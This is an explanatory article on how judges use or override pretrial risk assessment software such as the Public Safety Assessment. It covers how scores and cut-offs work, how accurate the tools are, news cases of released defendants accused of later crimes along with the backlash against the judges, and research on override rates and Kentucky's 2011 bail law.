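# When Judges Override Risk Assessment Software and a Released Defendant Reoffends: Responsibility, Public Backlash and the Evidence on Outcomes

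## What does the software tell the judge, and what counts as an override?

A pretrial risk assessment tool estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again while awaiting trial. Courts in much of the United States use these tools when deciding on pretrial release, which is a defendant's freedom between arrest and the end of the case. Software or a points table produces a risk score, and local policy usually attaches a recommendation to the score, such as "release" or "detain". The judge still makes the decision, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. Some overrides free people who then commit serious crimes. People then dispute who is responsible for the release, and public anger can change how judges decide later cases. Researchers have also studied whether outcomes would improve if judges overrode recommendations less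 often.

Scoring defendants predates the current argument about algorithms. Kentucky has done it since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. By 2019, about two-thirds of the counties in a national survey used a pretrial tool, according to *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021).

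### The bail hearing

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the procedure in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and early 2020. After an arrest, the pretrial services agency prepared a report for the judge. It gave two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of new criminal activity. It also gave the facts behind the scores, such as the number of prior arrests, and an automatic recommendation. The rest of the report held details that the scoring formula did not use, including a full description of the charges and the defendant's address. Economists use the term "private information" for anything the judge can see that the software does not use.

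The pretrial officer could disagree with the automatic recommendation and, with a supervisor's approval, propose another. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. In one redacted report, the defendant scored 4 for new crime and 5 for failure to appear, so the automatic recommendation was release with in-person check-ins. The defendant was homeless and faced a charge of endangering the welfare of children. The officer proposed harsher treatment, citing a threat to a victim, witness or the community, signs of mental illness, and an existing pretrial release on similar charges. The judge received both recommendations on one sheet.

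Judges in that city generally decided from the report before the hearing began. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes. A judge could release the defendant on recognizance (a promise to return, with no conditions), release with conditions such as reporting to an officer, set money bail, or order detention. Money bail typically required a deposit of 10% of the amount. Its effect depends on what the defendant can afford. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay, and McKay reports that he spent the next 83 days in jail.

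In Kentucky, a pretrial officer phones the judge within 24 hours of booking, and the judge decides in a few minutes (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). From 2011 to 2013, the period Albright studied, judges heard only the words "low", "moderate" or "high", not the points total. In Utah, judges make the first decision without a hearing, and no lawyer speaks for either side. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes judges there logging into an online system and reading the charges, a paragraph or two of sworn explanation from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history they choose to look up. In the paper's experiment, some judges' files also contained a risk score.

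### How a points table becomes a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the most widely used American tools. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, paid for its development, and dozens of jurisdictions now give it to judges. Its designers started with 960 possible risk factors and kept nine, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The points table has eleven rows because two more combine some of those nine factors. The version below follows *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that helps courts use the tool.

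| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | – | – | 2 |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
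| Prior violent convictions (one or two / three or more) | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court dates in past two years (one / two or more) | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

An invented defendant, aged 21, is under arrest for assault. He has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction for shoplifting, and one missed court date from last year. For failure to appear he gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which a conversion table turns into a score of 4 out of 6. For new arrest he gets 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, which becomes a 5. His violence total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, the lowest total that triggers a "violence flag". If he were 23 with the same record, he would lose the two points for age, and his new-arrest score would drop to 4.

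A 40-year-old man with no record who is charged with attempted murder gets no points on the first two scales and 2 on the third. His scores on the first two are both 1, the lowest possible, and he is not flagged.

That result follows from the formula's inputs. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff use only adult criminal and court records, not anything the defendant says in an interview. They classify the current charge only as violent or not violent. Neither a threat to a particular witness nor a psychiatric crisis adds points. Kentucky's older tool was broader and added points for lacking a settled local address or a means of support, and for a history of drug or alcohol abuse.

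Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing the field in *Man and Machine*, conclude that most tools in use around the world rely on classical statistics rather than machine learning. The only deployed machine-learning system they could identify belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker discloses little about it, seems to be roughly linear. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The PSA is simple enough to score by hand, although Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid this in order to avoid human error.

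A simple scoring system may lose little accuracy here. Angelova and colleagues found that the mid-Atlantic city's points-based scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a far more complex machine-learning model, a gradient-boosted decision tree. The inputs are few, age and criminal record, so a complex model has few hidden patterns to find in them.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

A score is a forecast of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a required court date or being arrested for a new offence while on release. A recommendation applies a policy to that forecast, recommending release when the defendant's score is at or below a cut-off. Data can supply the score, but somebody has to choose the cut-off.

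Kentucky shows how much the choice matters. Its tool ran from 0 to 24 points, and a pending case alone was worth 7. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone with fewer than 14 points, about 90% of cases. Before the law, judges had granted such release in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing habits would have sat at 4, and points out that the legislature could equally have picked 2. Consider a defendant with 7 points. Under a cut-off of 14, the advice is release without money bail. Suppose instead that the cut-off is 2 and that the policy advises money bail for anyone at or above it. The same 7 points, carrying the same forecast, now produce the opposite advice. (Kentucky itself made no recommendation for high scores.)

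Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right to call the choice of threshold normative. Setting it at a 20% chance of a new arrest means accepting, among defendants right at the threshold, one new arrest for every four people who are not rearrested, and statistics cannot determine whether that ratio is acceptable.

The score also estimates what happens if the defendant goes free, and Imai and colleagues object that this gives no information about how the same person would respond to bail. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would offend either way. Bail would prevent an offence by others and be counterproductive for the rest. Two people with identical scores can belong to different groups, so a high score is not by itself a reason to set bail.

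*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a study of New Mexico, points out that the PSA's uniform scores lead to different treatment in different places because the cut-offs are local. San Francisco's courts, sheriff and district attorney helped write a framework that turns the score into a recommendation to the judge (Skog and Lacoe, 2021, *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*). Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the PSA's support organisation, avoids the word "recommendation". Its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* instead refers to "presumptive" conditions, a starting point for the judge, and its model matrix leaves out detention because the law decides who is eligible for it. Guidance from California Courts (2024) treats detention the same way for a different tool. Where a court follows that model, a judge who detains a low-scoring defendant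 has not strictly contradicted the matrix.

The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges that someone with a clean record on a first-degree violent charge will score very low, and it notes that many jurisdictions tell judges to consider stricter conditions for such charges whatever the score. But *Responsible Use of the PSA*, from the same organisation, opposes automatic increases based on the charge and leaves exceptions to the judge, case by case. Whether researchers count a strict order as an override therefore depends on local policy. A judge who imposes strict conditions on a low-scoring defendant charged with attempted murder is overriding the recommendation unless local policy raises the release level for that charge.

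### Lenient and harsh overrides

An override is lenient if the judge's order is less strict than the recommendation, and harsh if it is stricter. The two can differ on whether to detain the defendant or on the conditions of release. Classifying each recommendation and each order as either "release" or "detain" gives four combinations.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | What the judge has done | Can it end in a visible failure? |
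|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Followed the recommendation | Yes |
| Release | Detain | Harsh override | No |
| Detain | Release | Lenient override | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | Followed the recommendation | No |

Only release can lead to a missed hearing or a new victim. Detention also produces mistakes, because some people in jail would have returned to court and harmed nobody, but no one can identify them. McKay suggests that this imbalance may push decision-makers towards harshness. A judge is especially open to blame after a lenient override, because the file contains a stricter written recommendation.

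Money bail is hard to place in the table because a defendant who posts it is released. Albright assumes in her model that a judge's reputation doesn't suffer when someone offends after posting bail, because the harsh choice to require bail then looks justified. That assumption seems too generous to the judge when the bail was small.

Researchers also classify money bail differently. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant who pays as released and one who cannot pay as detained. Imai and colleagues classify cases by the judge's order, comparing cash bail with release without it. If the recommendation is release, the judge sets bail at $500, and the defendant pays that afternoon, the case would count as an override in the Utah data but not in the mid-Atlantic data. The 18% override rate in the mid-Atlantic city therefore cannot be compared with a Utah figure without adjustment. That rate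 also includes cases in which the judge followed a pretrial officer's harsher advice instead of the software's recommendation.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually measure how well these tools rank defendants by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen released defendant who was later arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools put such a pair in the wrong order between 27 and 36 times in 100.

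The review calls this "good to excellent" validity by the standards of criminal justice research, where 0.65 is enough to count as good. Later evaluations of the PSA found values near the bottom of the range or below it. *PSA Research*, a digest of evaluations from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, gives 0.62 to 0.65 in Fulton County, Georgia, and 0.64 to 0.68 in Thurston County, Washington. An evaluation that Severson and colleagues cite found 0.57 for violent arrests in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which is not far from chance.

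Even so, the scores separate groups of people quite well. In New Jersey, 9% of released defendants with the lowest new-arrest score faced a new charge before their case ended, compared with 53% of those with the highest. In the New Mexico study, the court appearance rate fell from 90% at the lowest failure-to-appear score to 48.5% at the highest. The scores are less helpful to a judge deciding about one person, since nearly half of the New Jersey defendants with the highest new-arrest score faced no new charge.

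Violent crime, the kind that brings public anger, is the hardest to predict because it is rare. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that typically from less than 1% to 3% of people on release are rearrested for a violent crime, though some PSA evaluations found higher rates, including 8.3% in Pierce County, Washington. In Harris County, Texas, 10.2% of released defendants with the PSA's violence flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 3.6% of those without it. Flagged defendants were nearly three times as likely to have such an arrest, but about nine in ten did not. At the Harris County rates, if 13% of defendants had the flag, as in the New Mexico sample, about 70% of those with a new violent arrest would be people without the flag.

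The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group that once promoted these tools, turned against them in 2020 and called their output "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that judges must assess risk in a few minutes with or without a tool, so it is fair to compare the tools with unaided human judgement. They are right, but that comparison is difficult to make.

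### The outcomes nobody observes

All of these accuracy figures describe released defendants. No one can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court or committed a crime, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Let *Y\** equal 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct when released and 0 if not, and let *D* equal 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not. Court records contain only *Y* = *D* × *Y\**. *Y* is 0 for every detained defendant, so a record without misconduct can mean either that the defendant committed none after release or that the defendant was never released.

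To build the PSA, its designers collected 1,515,051 cases but could use only the 746,525 in which the defendant got out at some point before trial. Some detained defendants have low scores. In Fulton County, nearly 40% of them scored 1 or 2 for failure to appear.

A judge's decision to detain someone the software recommended releasing is hard to evaluate because no one can observe what that defendant would have done if released. Suppose the software recommends release for 100 defendants. The judge detains 20 and releases 80, of whom 12 miss court or are arrested again, so the observed misconduct rate is 15%. Had the judge followed every recommendation, the rate would have been 12% if all 20 detainees were harmless and 32% if none were. We can't tell from the records of the 80 whether the judge prevented a lot of misconduct by spotting real danger in the other 20 files or jailed 20 people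 for nothing on a hunch.

Real data can be just as inconclusive. Angelova and colleagues tested two extreme assumptions about the detained defendants in their city, that none would have committed misconduct if released and that all would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. To narrow that range, they used the nearly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

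## What happened in the cases that caused public anger?

In the best-known American cases in which police accused a released defendant of a killing, there is little evidence that the judge ignored a warning from the software. In San Francisco in 2017 and in Pittsburgh in 2023, the judge followed the recommendation. Pittsburgh judges also overrode recommendations at least three times, once before a killing. In the remaining cases, the recommendation is not publicly known, or accounts of the release don't mention a risk tool.

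The table sorts ten releases into the four combinations of recommendation and decision. All ten made the news, so they are not a fair sample and can't show how often following the software ends badly.

| Release | Recommendation | Judge's order | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2017 (Mims) | Release with check-ins, based on a faulty score | Release with check-ins | Followed |
| Pittsburgh, 2023 (Quesen) | Release with conditions | Release with conditions | Followed |
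| Pittsburgh, 2023 (Pichardo Cepeda) | Detain | Release | Lenient override |
| Pittsburgh, 2024 (Craddock) | Detain | Release | Lenient override |
| Pittsburgh, 2024 (Moseby) | Detain, from a hearing in 2023 | Release to an unlocked facility | Lenient override |
| Pittsburgh, 2026 (Hemingway) | Not reported | Release | Unknown |
| Waukesha, 2021 (Brooks) | Did not reach the prosecutor | Bail of $1,000, which he paid | Unknown |
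| Charlotte, 2025 (Brown) | No tool mentioned | Release on a written promise | Unknown |
| Chicago, 2024 (Beldie) | Not stated | Release with a GPS monitor | Unknown |
| King County, 2013 (Lewis) | No tool mentioned | Release | Unknown |

### San Francisco: a recommendation built on a faulty score

In July 2017, Lamonte Mims, 19, was on felony probation for breaking into cars at Twin Peaks, a tourist spot, and had already spent three months in jail for the break-ins. Police arrested him again on July 4 for possessing a gun and violating the terms of his supervision. His PSA score led to a recommendation that he be released under "assertive case management", a programme of check-ins. Judge Sharon Reardon followed the recommendation and released him on July 11, according to an NPR report carried by WGBH.

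Five days later, Edward French, a 71-year-old film scout, went to Twin Peaks to photograph the sunrise. Somebody took his camera and shot him dead. Prosecutors charged Mims and Fantasy Decuir, 20, and said they had video of Decuir shooting French while Mims robbed him. Both had pleaded not guilty by the time NPR reported on the case later that year.

The score was apparently wrong. Nancy Rubin ran the Pretrial Diversion Project, the non-profit that operated the tool for the sheriff's office. She said a staff member had miscounted the days Mims had previously spent in jail. Past jail time affects only the PSA's new-arrest score, and a sentence must be at least 14 days to count. A miscount could lower that score by one level. Rubin did not give NPR a corrected score, so it is unclear whether a correct count would have changed the recommendation. She promised to retrain her staff in reading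 jail sentences on criminal records. A spokesman for the district attorney said the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions".

French's partner, Brian Higginbotham, blamed the judge, calling the release "insane" and wanting Reardon held accountable. Others blamed the tool. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor and union official, argued that judges find it very hard to go against an assessment "couched in science". Chris Blaylock, a New Jersey bail bondsman, complained that a "Magic 8-ball" had replaced judicial discretion. His trade loses business wherever courts release people without money bail.

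These critics thought Reardon had trusted the software too much. They had a point, because she also had Mims's criminal record and the new charges, and the mistake in the score did not keep her from knowing about the gun. Possessing a gun adds no PSA points unless local staff classify the charge as violent, so a judge could weigh it separately. San Francisco's court declined to discuss the case, and WGBH reported no action against Reardon.

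### Pittsburgh: one judge, two overrides and a recommendation followed

Judges in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide on bail at a brief first hearing called an arraignment, where they get a recommendation from the county's pretrial services division. Xander Orenstein was elected as a district judge in 2021 after campaigning to end cash bail, and twice rejected advice to keep a defendant in jail.

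Police arrested Yan Carlos Pichardo Cepeda at Pittsburgh's Greyhound station in August 2023 with what they said were nine kilograms of fentanyl. Pretrial services recommended holding him without bond. According to TribLive, a local news outlet, the agency cited seven prior arrests, two misdemeanour convictions, and pending cases in New York for grand larceny and sexual assault. Orenstein released him on a non-monetary bond, which requires no payment but can carry conditions. The district attorney asked for a review, but Pichardo Cepeda never came to the hearing. New York police arrested him in February 2024.

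Hermas Craddock came before Orenstein on April 10, 2024. State police said he had fled a traffic stop at high speed, almost rammed two patrol cars and thrown a gun out of the window. Ward reported in *Allegheny County courts bar controversial district judge from presiding over arraignments* that pretrial services recommended denying bail, but Orenstein again set a non-monetary bond. After the district attorney objected, another judge, Edward Borkowski, revoked the bond at a hearing that Craddock did not attend. CBS News later reported that police had caught Craddock in Florida.

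Both men missed court, but these reports describe no violent crime by either of them while free. CBS News' *District Judge Xander Orenstein removed from hearing arraignments* reports that Susan Evashavik DiLucente, the county's president judge, who had heard complaints from law enforcement, still removed Orenstein from arraignments indefinitely after Craddock failed to appear. A court spokesman would not tell Ward what had prompted the removal. Orenstein continued to preside over preliminary hearings.

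Craddock was free on a $25,000 bond in an earlier gun case when he fled from the police. A different district judge had set that bond, and Ward's article contains no criticism of that judge. This fits Albright's assumption that a judge's reputation does not suffer when someone reoffends after posting money bail.

The killing that brought calls for Orenstein's resignation followed an earlier decision in which Orenstein had not overridden a recommendation. In June 2023 police accused Anthony Quesen, a homeless man in his twenties, of struggling with a man, pulling a Fitbit off his wrist and jumping into the Allegheny River to get away. Quesen underwent a psychiatric evaluation. At his arraignment nine days after the incident, pretrial services recommended release without cash bail, provided that he continued mental health treatment and stayed away from the victim and the victim's family. *Dave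 McCormick joins Republican chorus calling for local judge to resign* (Deto, 2024) describes court records showing that Orenstein followed the recommendation. The records do not establish whether the agency's staff had followed their own software, since officers can depart from a score before the judge sees anything.

In October 2024 someone stabbed Benjamin Brallier to death while he was jogging on the Montour Trail outside Pittsburgh. Brallier, 44, was a liquor enforcement officer with the state police. Police charged Quesen with homicide.

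Critics grouped this case with Orenstein's earlier ones. Sam DeMarco, who chaired the county's Republican committee, said that "Orenstein has released other dangerous suspects without bail in the past", the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) reported. That was true, but Orenstein had rejected the agency's advice in those cases and followed it in Quesen's. Devlin Robinson, a Republican state senator, called for impeachment. Dave McCormick, the Republican candidate in a close US Senate race, held a news conference on the trail a week before the election and blamed the death on Orenstein's support for non-monetary bond. Kulik (2024), a Democratic state representative, joined the criticism, demanding Orenstein's resignation and an investigation by the state's Supreme Court and bringing up Orenstein's earlier removal from arraignments.

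Several lawyers thought the release was ordinary. Bill Difenderfer, a criminal defence lawyer, noted that Quesen had no prior offences and said he would "fully expect" a magistrate to release such a client, according to WESA's *Controversial Pittsburgh magistrate's bail decision 'nothing unusual', say some* (2024). Bruce Ledewitz, a law professor at Duquesne University, said an armed robbery would have been different, and called the criticism of Orenstein second-guessing. But he thought Orenstein's earlier releases might make impeachment more likely.

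Tanisha Long, a community legal organiser, argued that cash bail would not have prevented the killing. She told WESA that charitable bail funds would have paid any amount under $20,000, and the killing came 16 months after the release. This responds to people who wanted cash bail, but not to those who said Quesen should have stayed in jail. Long also attributed part of the hostility to Orenstein being nonbinary.

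An editorial in TribLive, which had applauded Orenstein's removal from arraignments in April, declined to treat Quesen's release the same way because "Orenstein did what was recommended". The editorial was right to distinguish the two, because if the release was a mistake, pretrial services made it first. Yet the politicians directed their demands at Orenstein. The state court administrator confirmed the week of the killing that Orenstein was still on the bench. Valerie Gaydos, a state representative whose district includes part of the trail, asked the state's judicial conduct board to investigate Orenstein's bail decisions.

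### An override that came before a killing

Isreal Moseby was 17 when police arrested him in 2023 on charges of stabbing a woman in the neck. At his first bond hearing, on October 20, the public defender's office proposed placing him with family. Pretrial services, which had assessed his risk, recommended that he stay in jail, according to TribLive. Borkowski, the judge who had revoked Craddock's bond, thought Moseby was dangerous and repeatedly refused to release him.

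Moseby's lawyers, who said he was not competent to stand trial, then took the matter to Michael McCarthy, a judge in the court's Orphans' division, outside the criminal division. TribLive reported that the district attorney's office did not attend the December hearing, although the law required it to. McCarthy allowed Moseby to move to an unlocked community facility. Moseby walked away from the facility in May 2025, and police say he shot and killed Samantha Howells on June 4.

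McCarthy's order was a lenient override, though the recommendation was more than a year old by then. The case is a poor test of judgement against software because McCarthy decided without hearing from the prosecution, whose evidence a careful judge needs with or without a risk score.

Some of the blame fell on the defence. Ward (2025) reported in *Allegheny County judge rebukes public defender in controversial bail decision* that Borkowski spent several minutes in open court demanding an explanation from Moseby's public defender. The president judge responded with a memo reminding the county's 43 judges to handle only cases in their own divisions, Ward reported in *Botched bail hearing sparks memo to judges in wake of homicide*. The memo tightened the rules on who hears a bail request but left criminal division judges free to override the risk assessment software.

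### Cases where the advice is unknown

Pittsburgh had another such case in September 2026. Just after midnight on September 24, an intruder stabbed Idris Evans, a children's critical care doctor, in his home in the suburb of Edgewood. Evans died, and his wife survived her wounds. She told police that the attacker wore only underwear and claimed to be God. Police had arrested the suspect, Elijah Hemingway, 32, in July over a February break-in at his ex-girlfriend's home, and a judge had released him on a non-monetary bond. His record in the county courts went back to 2016, according to WRGA's *Suspect in Pittsburgh doctor’s murder had been released without bail* (2026), a republished Fox News report.

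Hemingway faces charges that include criminal homicide, aggravated assault and burglary, and no court has convicted him of any of them. A hearing scheduled for October 20 in the earlier burglary case did not take place because of a request for a psychological evaluation, according to WPXI's *Request for psychological evaluation for man accused of killing pediatric doctor* (2026).

News coverage in the weeks after the killing did not name the judge who released Hemingway or give the recommendation from pretrial services. Politicians responded before either was reported. Jeremy Shaffer, a Republican state representative, said that "we had the ability to put that attacker behind bars". He and other Republicans announced a bill that would make judges explain in writing why they grant bail, as reported in WPXI's *Lawmakers introduce bill designed to create stricter bail guidelines* (2026). Robinson,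 who had called for Orenstein's impeachment two years earlier, supported it. The judge may have overridden the recommendation or followed it, as Orenstein had with Quesen. Until someone publishes the recommendation, the case can't be used as evidence for either view.

On November 21, 2021, Darrell Brooks drove an SUV through a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, and killed six people. He was free on $1,000 bail from neighbouring Milwaukee County, where prosecutors had accused him earlier that month of running over the mother of his child. John Chisholm, the Milwaukee County district attorney, told county supervisors that an overworked assistant prosecutor had asked for that amount without seeing Brooks's risk assessment, because nobody had uploaded it to the office's case management system. His explanation did not establish whether the court commissioner who set the bail had seen the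 assessment.

A jury convicted Brooks in October 2022 on six counts of first-degree intentional homicide, and he is serving life in prison. Much of the anger was directed at Chisholm, whose office admitted that its bail request had been too low. The public saw $1,000 bail as no different from no bail, so it did not protect him from blame. Albright's assumption about reputations may still hold for a larger bond, such as Craddock's $25,000.

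In Charlotte, North Carolina, magistrate Teresa Stokes released DeCarlos Brown Jr. on January 21, 2025, on his written promise to appear in court. Police had arrested him for misusing 911. He had told officers who came to check on him that a "man-made" material in his body controlled his movements, and he called 911 again when they said it was a medical matter. Brown was homeless and had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and a 2014 conviction for armed robbery. On August 22, someone stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, in the neck on a light rail train, and she died at the scene. Police charged Brown with first-degree murder. These details come from the Washington Examiner's *Judge who released Charlotte light rail killer has history of addiction activism*, whose headline calls Brown the killer although the charge had not been proved.

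The article mentions no risk tool. The critics of Stokes it cited pointed to Brown's record and illness. Zack Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said she had not adequately considered how dangerous he would be. Social media users flooded the Facebook page of a local clinic where they believed she worked, and the clinic replied that it had nothing to do with the matter. The Washington Examiner reported no sanction against Stokes in the weeks after the killing.

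The link between her decision and the killing is weaker than the criticism implied. The charge was a Class 1 misdemeanour, which carries a maximum sentence of 120 days in North Carolina. Even if Brown had gone to jail in January and received the maximum, the sentence would have ended in May. In July, closer to the killing, Brown's public defender questioned his mental competence, and another judge, Roy Wiggins, ordered an evaluation but did not detain him. Nobody completed the evaluation. Spencer Merriweather, the local district attorney, pointed to a shortage of psychiatric beds and a high legal bar for committing someone to hospital. A stricter bail order would not have fixed either problem.

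On October 9, 2024, a Chicago judge declined to detain Constantin Beldie and ordered a GPS monitor, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's own account, *Cook County Chief Judge Timothy C. Evans issued the following statement*. Beldie's wife, Lacramioara, died on November 19. Police said Beldie had stabbed her and then killed himself, so there was no trial.

Chief Judge Evans wrote that Illinois law presumes release unless prosecutors prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is a threat that no conditions could contain. He called the prosecutors' presentation incomplete. They did not object when the defence told the court that Beldie had no history of domestic violence and had never violated a no-contact order. On October 10, the day after the hearing, Beldie entered an area he was barred from. A GPS technician failed to report the violation to the court and resigned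 during the disciplinary process that followed.

Evans was defending his own court, so his criticism of the prosecutors deserves some caution. His admission about the technician is easier to believe, because it counts against the court's own probation department. It also matters for assessing the judge's decision, since the judge had chosen release with monitoring and the monitoring failed within a day.

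The statement gives no score or recommendation for Beldie. Illinois courts may use a risk tool but do not have to. The tool Cook County then used required an interview with the defendant, and Evans said the court would explore one that includes an interview with the survivor. When the danger is to one particular person, she may know things that the defendant is unlikely to volunteer. Thomas Nowinski, a judge in the domestic violence division, moved in January 2025 to a court that hears misdemeanour and traffic cases. Evans said Nowinski and his presiding judge had both asked for the transfer.

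### What the critics thought the judge had ignored

The criticism of Orenstein in April 2024 was accurate about the advice, because Orenstein had gone against a recommendation to detain in both cases. Six months later, McCormick attributed Quesen's release to a judge with progressive politics, although court records showed that the pretrial agency had proposed it. In San Francisco, people knew that Reardon had followed the PSA, and some were angry for that reason.

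Most of the critics in Charlotte and in Pittsburgh in 2026 did not mention software. They accused judges of ignoring past arrests and signs of mental illness. But a long record does not always lead to a recommendation to detain, so a judge can follow the recommendation and still release someone whose file, after a killing, looks alarming.

Ronald Kessler, a retired judge, described such a decision in *I Set a Defendant Free And Got Blamed When He Raped Someone*, an essay for the Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice. In March 2013 he was chief criminal judge of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, and had arraigned or heard bail motions for about a hundred people that month. One of them, Ricky Lee Lewis, was charged with failing to register as a sex offender. Kessler mentions no risk tool, but the prosecutor recommended strict terms, asking for $30,000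 in cash bail and citing convictions for forcible rape in 1993 and statutory rape in 1985.

Kessler released Lewis after seeing no violent conviction in the previous 20 years. He also noticed that Lewis stayed in the courtroom after his lawyer warned him he might be detained, when people in that position often slip away. No points table would have included that observation. It seemed a good sign that Lewis would return to court, but it was weak evidence of whether he would hurt anyone.

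A week later police arrested Lewis on suspicion of kidnapping and raping an 18-year-old woman. Prosecutors charged him with both crimes in the first degree, and he later pleaded guilty to lesser charges in exchange for a seven-year sentence. The *Seattle Times* put Kessler's photograph on its front page, below Lewis's mugshot. Kessler told the paper he was sorry he had been wrong. Online commenters called Kessler "vermin". A representative of the jail officers' union said that sorry was not good enough, and went on talk radio to urge listeners to remember the case at the next judicial election.

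Kessler does not report any formal discipline. He complained that the article blamed him for the crime without explaining that the law presumes release before trial. He invited its reporter, Christine Clarridge, to sit beside him on the bench for a morning and read what he read. That day he released another man charged with failing to register as a sex offender, whose bail was set at $30,000 and who, like Lewis, had come to court in answer to a mailed summons. Clarridge's second front-page article, in June 2013, was about how quickly a judge has to weigh public safety against a defendant's rights.

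## How often do judges depart from the recommendation, and what does having it change?

Studies of ordinary cases suggest that judges are willing to go against a risk assessment. In Kentucky, the typical judge rejected lenient recommendations about two-thirds of the time. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge the PSA in half of the cases and withheld it in the other half, and the judge set cash bail almost equally often in both. By contrast, Eric Siddall, the prosecutor who criticised the release of Lamonte Mims, argued that judges find it very hard to go against an assessment.

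### Override rates in four places

Writing for the American Constitution Society, a progressive legal organisation, the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared recommendations with decisions in Kentucky and Virginia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a figure for Dane County. The table also includes the 18% that Angelova and colleagues found in a mid-Atlantic city.

| Place and decision | Recommendation | How often judges departed from it | Direction |
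|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, bail | Release without money bail, for low and moderate scores | About 63% (median judge) | Harsh |
| Virginia, sentencing | A lighter alternative to prison or jail, for low scores | About 60% (median judge) | Harsh |
| Dane County, bail | Release on a signature, or cash bail | About 30% of cases | Both |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Release or detention | 18% of cases | Both |

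Judges varied widely around the two medians. Some Kentucky judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-scoring defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. In Virginia, the strictest judges gave the lighter alternative to around 20% of low-risk offenders, and the most lenient gave it to almost 70%. Some of this variation may come from differences in their cases, or from a shortage of alternatives to jail in some counties.

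The four rates are hard to compare. Kentucky's is high partly because the legislature chose a cut-off far more lenient than the judges' existing practice. A judge who kept deciding cases as before would have overridden most of the recommendations, so a high rate doesn't prove that judges distrusted the scores.

The count also depends on how a study treats money bail. Stevenson and Doleac treat any demand for money as a departure from Kentucky's recommendation, even if the defendant paid and went home, whereas Angelova and colleagues count that defendant as released. After Kentucky's law took effect, about 67% of low- and moderate-scoring defendants got out before trial and about 33% stayed in jail. If only those who stayed in jail counted as overrides, Kentucky's override rate would be nearer 33% than 63%. This estimate is rough because 67% is a statewide average and 63% describes the median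 judge.

Kentucky made no recommendation for high scores, so its judges could not make a lenient override. The Virginia figure covers only offenders recommended for lighter treatment. The rates for Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city also cover strict recommendations, and they count both harsher and more lenient departures from the advice.

Even a perfectly measured override rate would not show how much a tool influences judges. A judge who never looks at the recommendations might still make the recommended decision in 70 cases out of 100. Her override rate would be 30%, the same as that of a judge who studies every recommendation and rejects three in ten. To measure the tool's influence, researchers need to know what judges would have decided without it.

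### Kentucky after the 2011 law

Until June 2011, Kentucky judges did not have to consider a defendant's risk level, though Albright estimates that they were already using it in about 80% of cases. A new law then required them to consider it when deciding bail and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the cost of a jail and prison population that had grown substantially over the previous decade. Judges could still override the default by giving the pretrial officer a reason over the phone, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

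In the months after the change, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson cited in The Intercept (2020), an American news site. But the total number of people released rose much less. Stevenson and Doleac show that the release rate among defendants with low and moderate scores rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed every recommendation, that rate would have risen by 37 points.

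The law affected bail more than pretrial detention because many defendants who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. It saved them money but freed few people who would otherwise have been jailed until trial.

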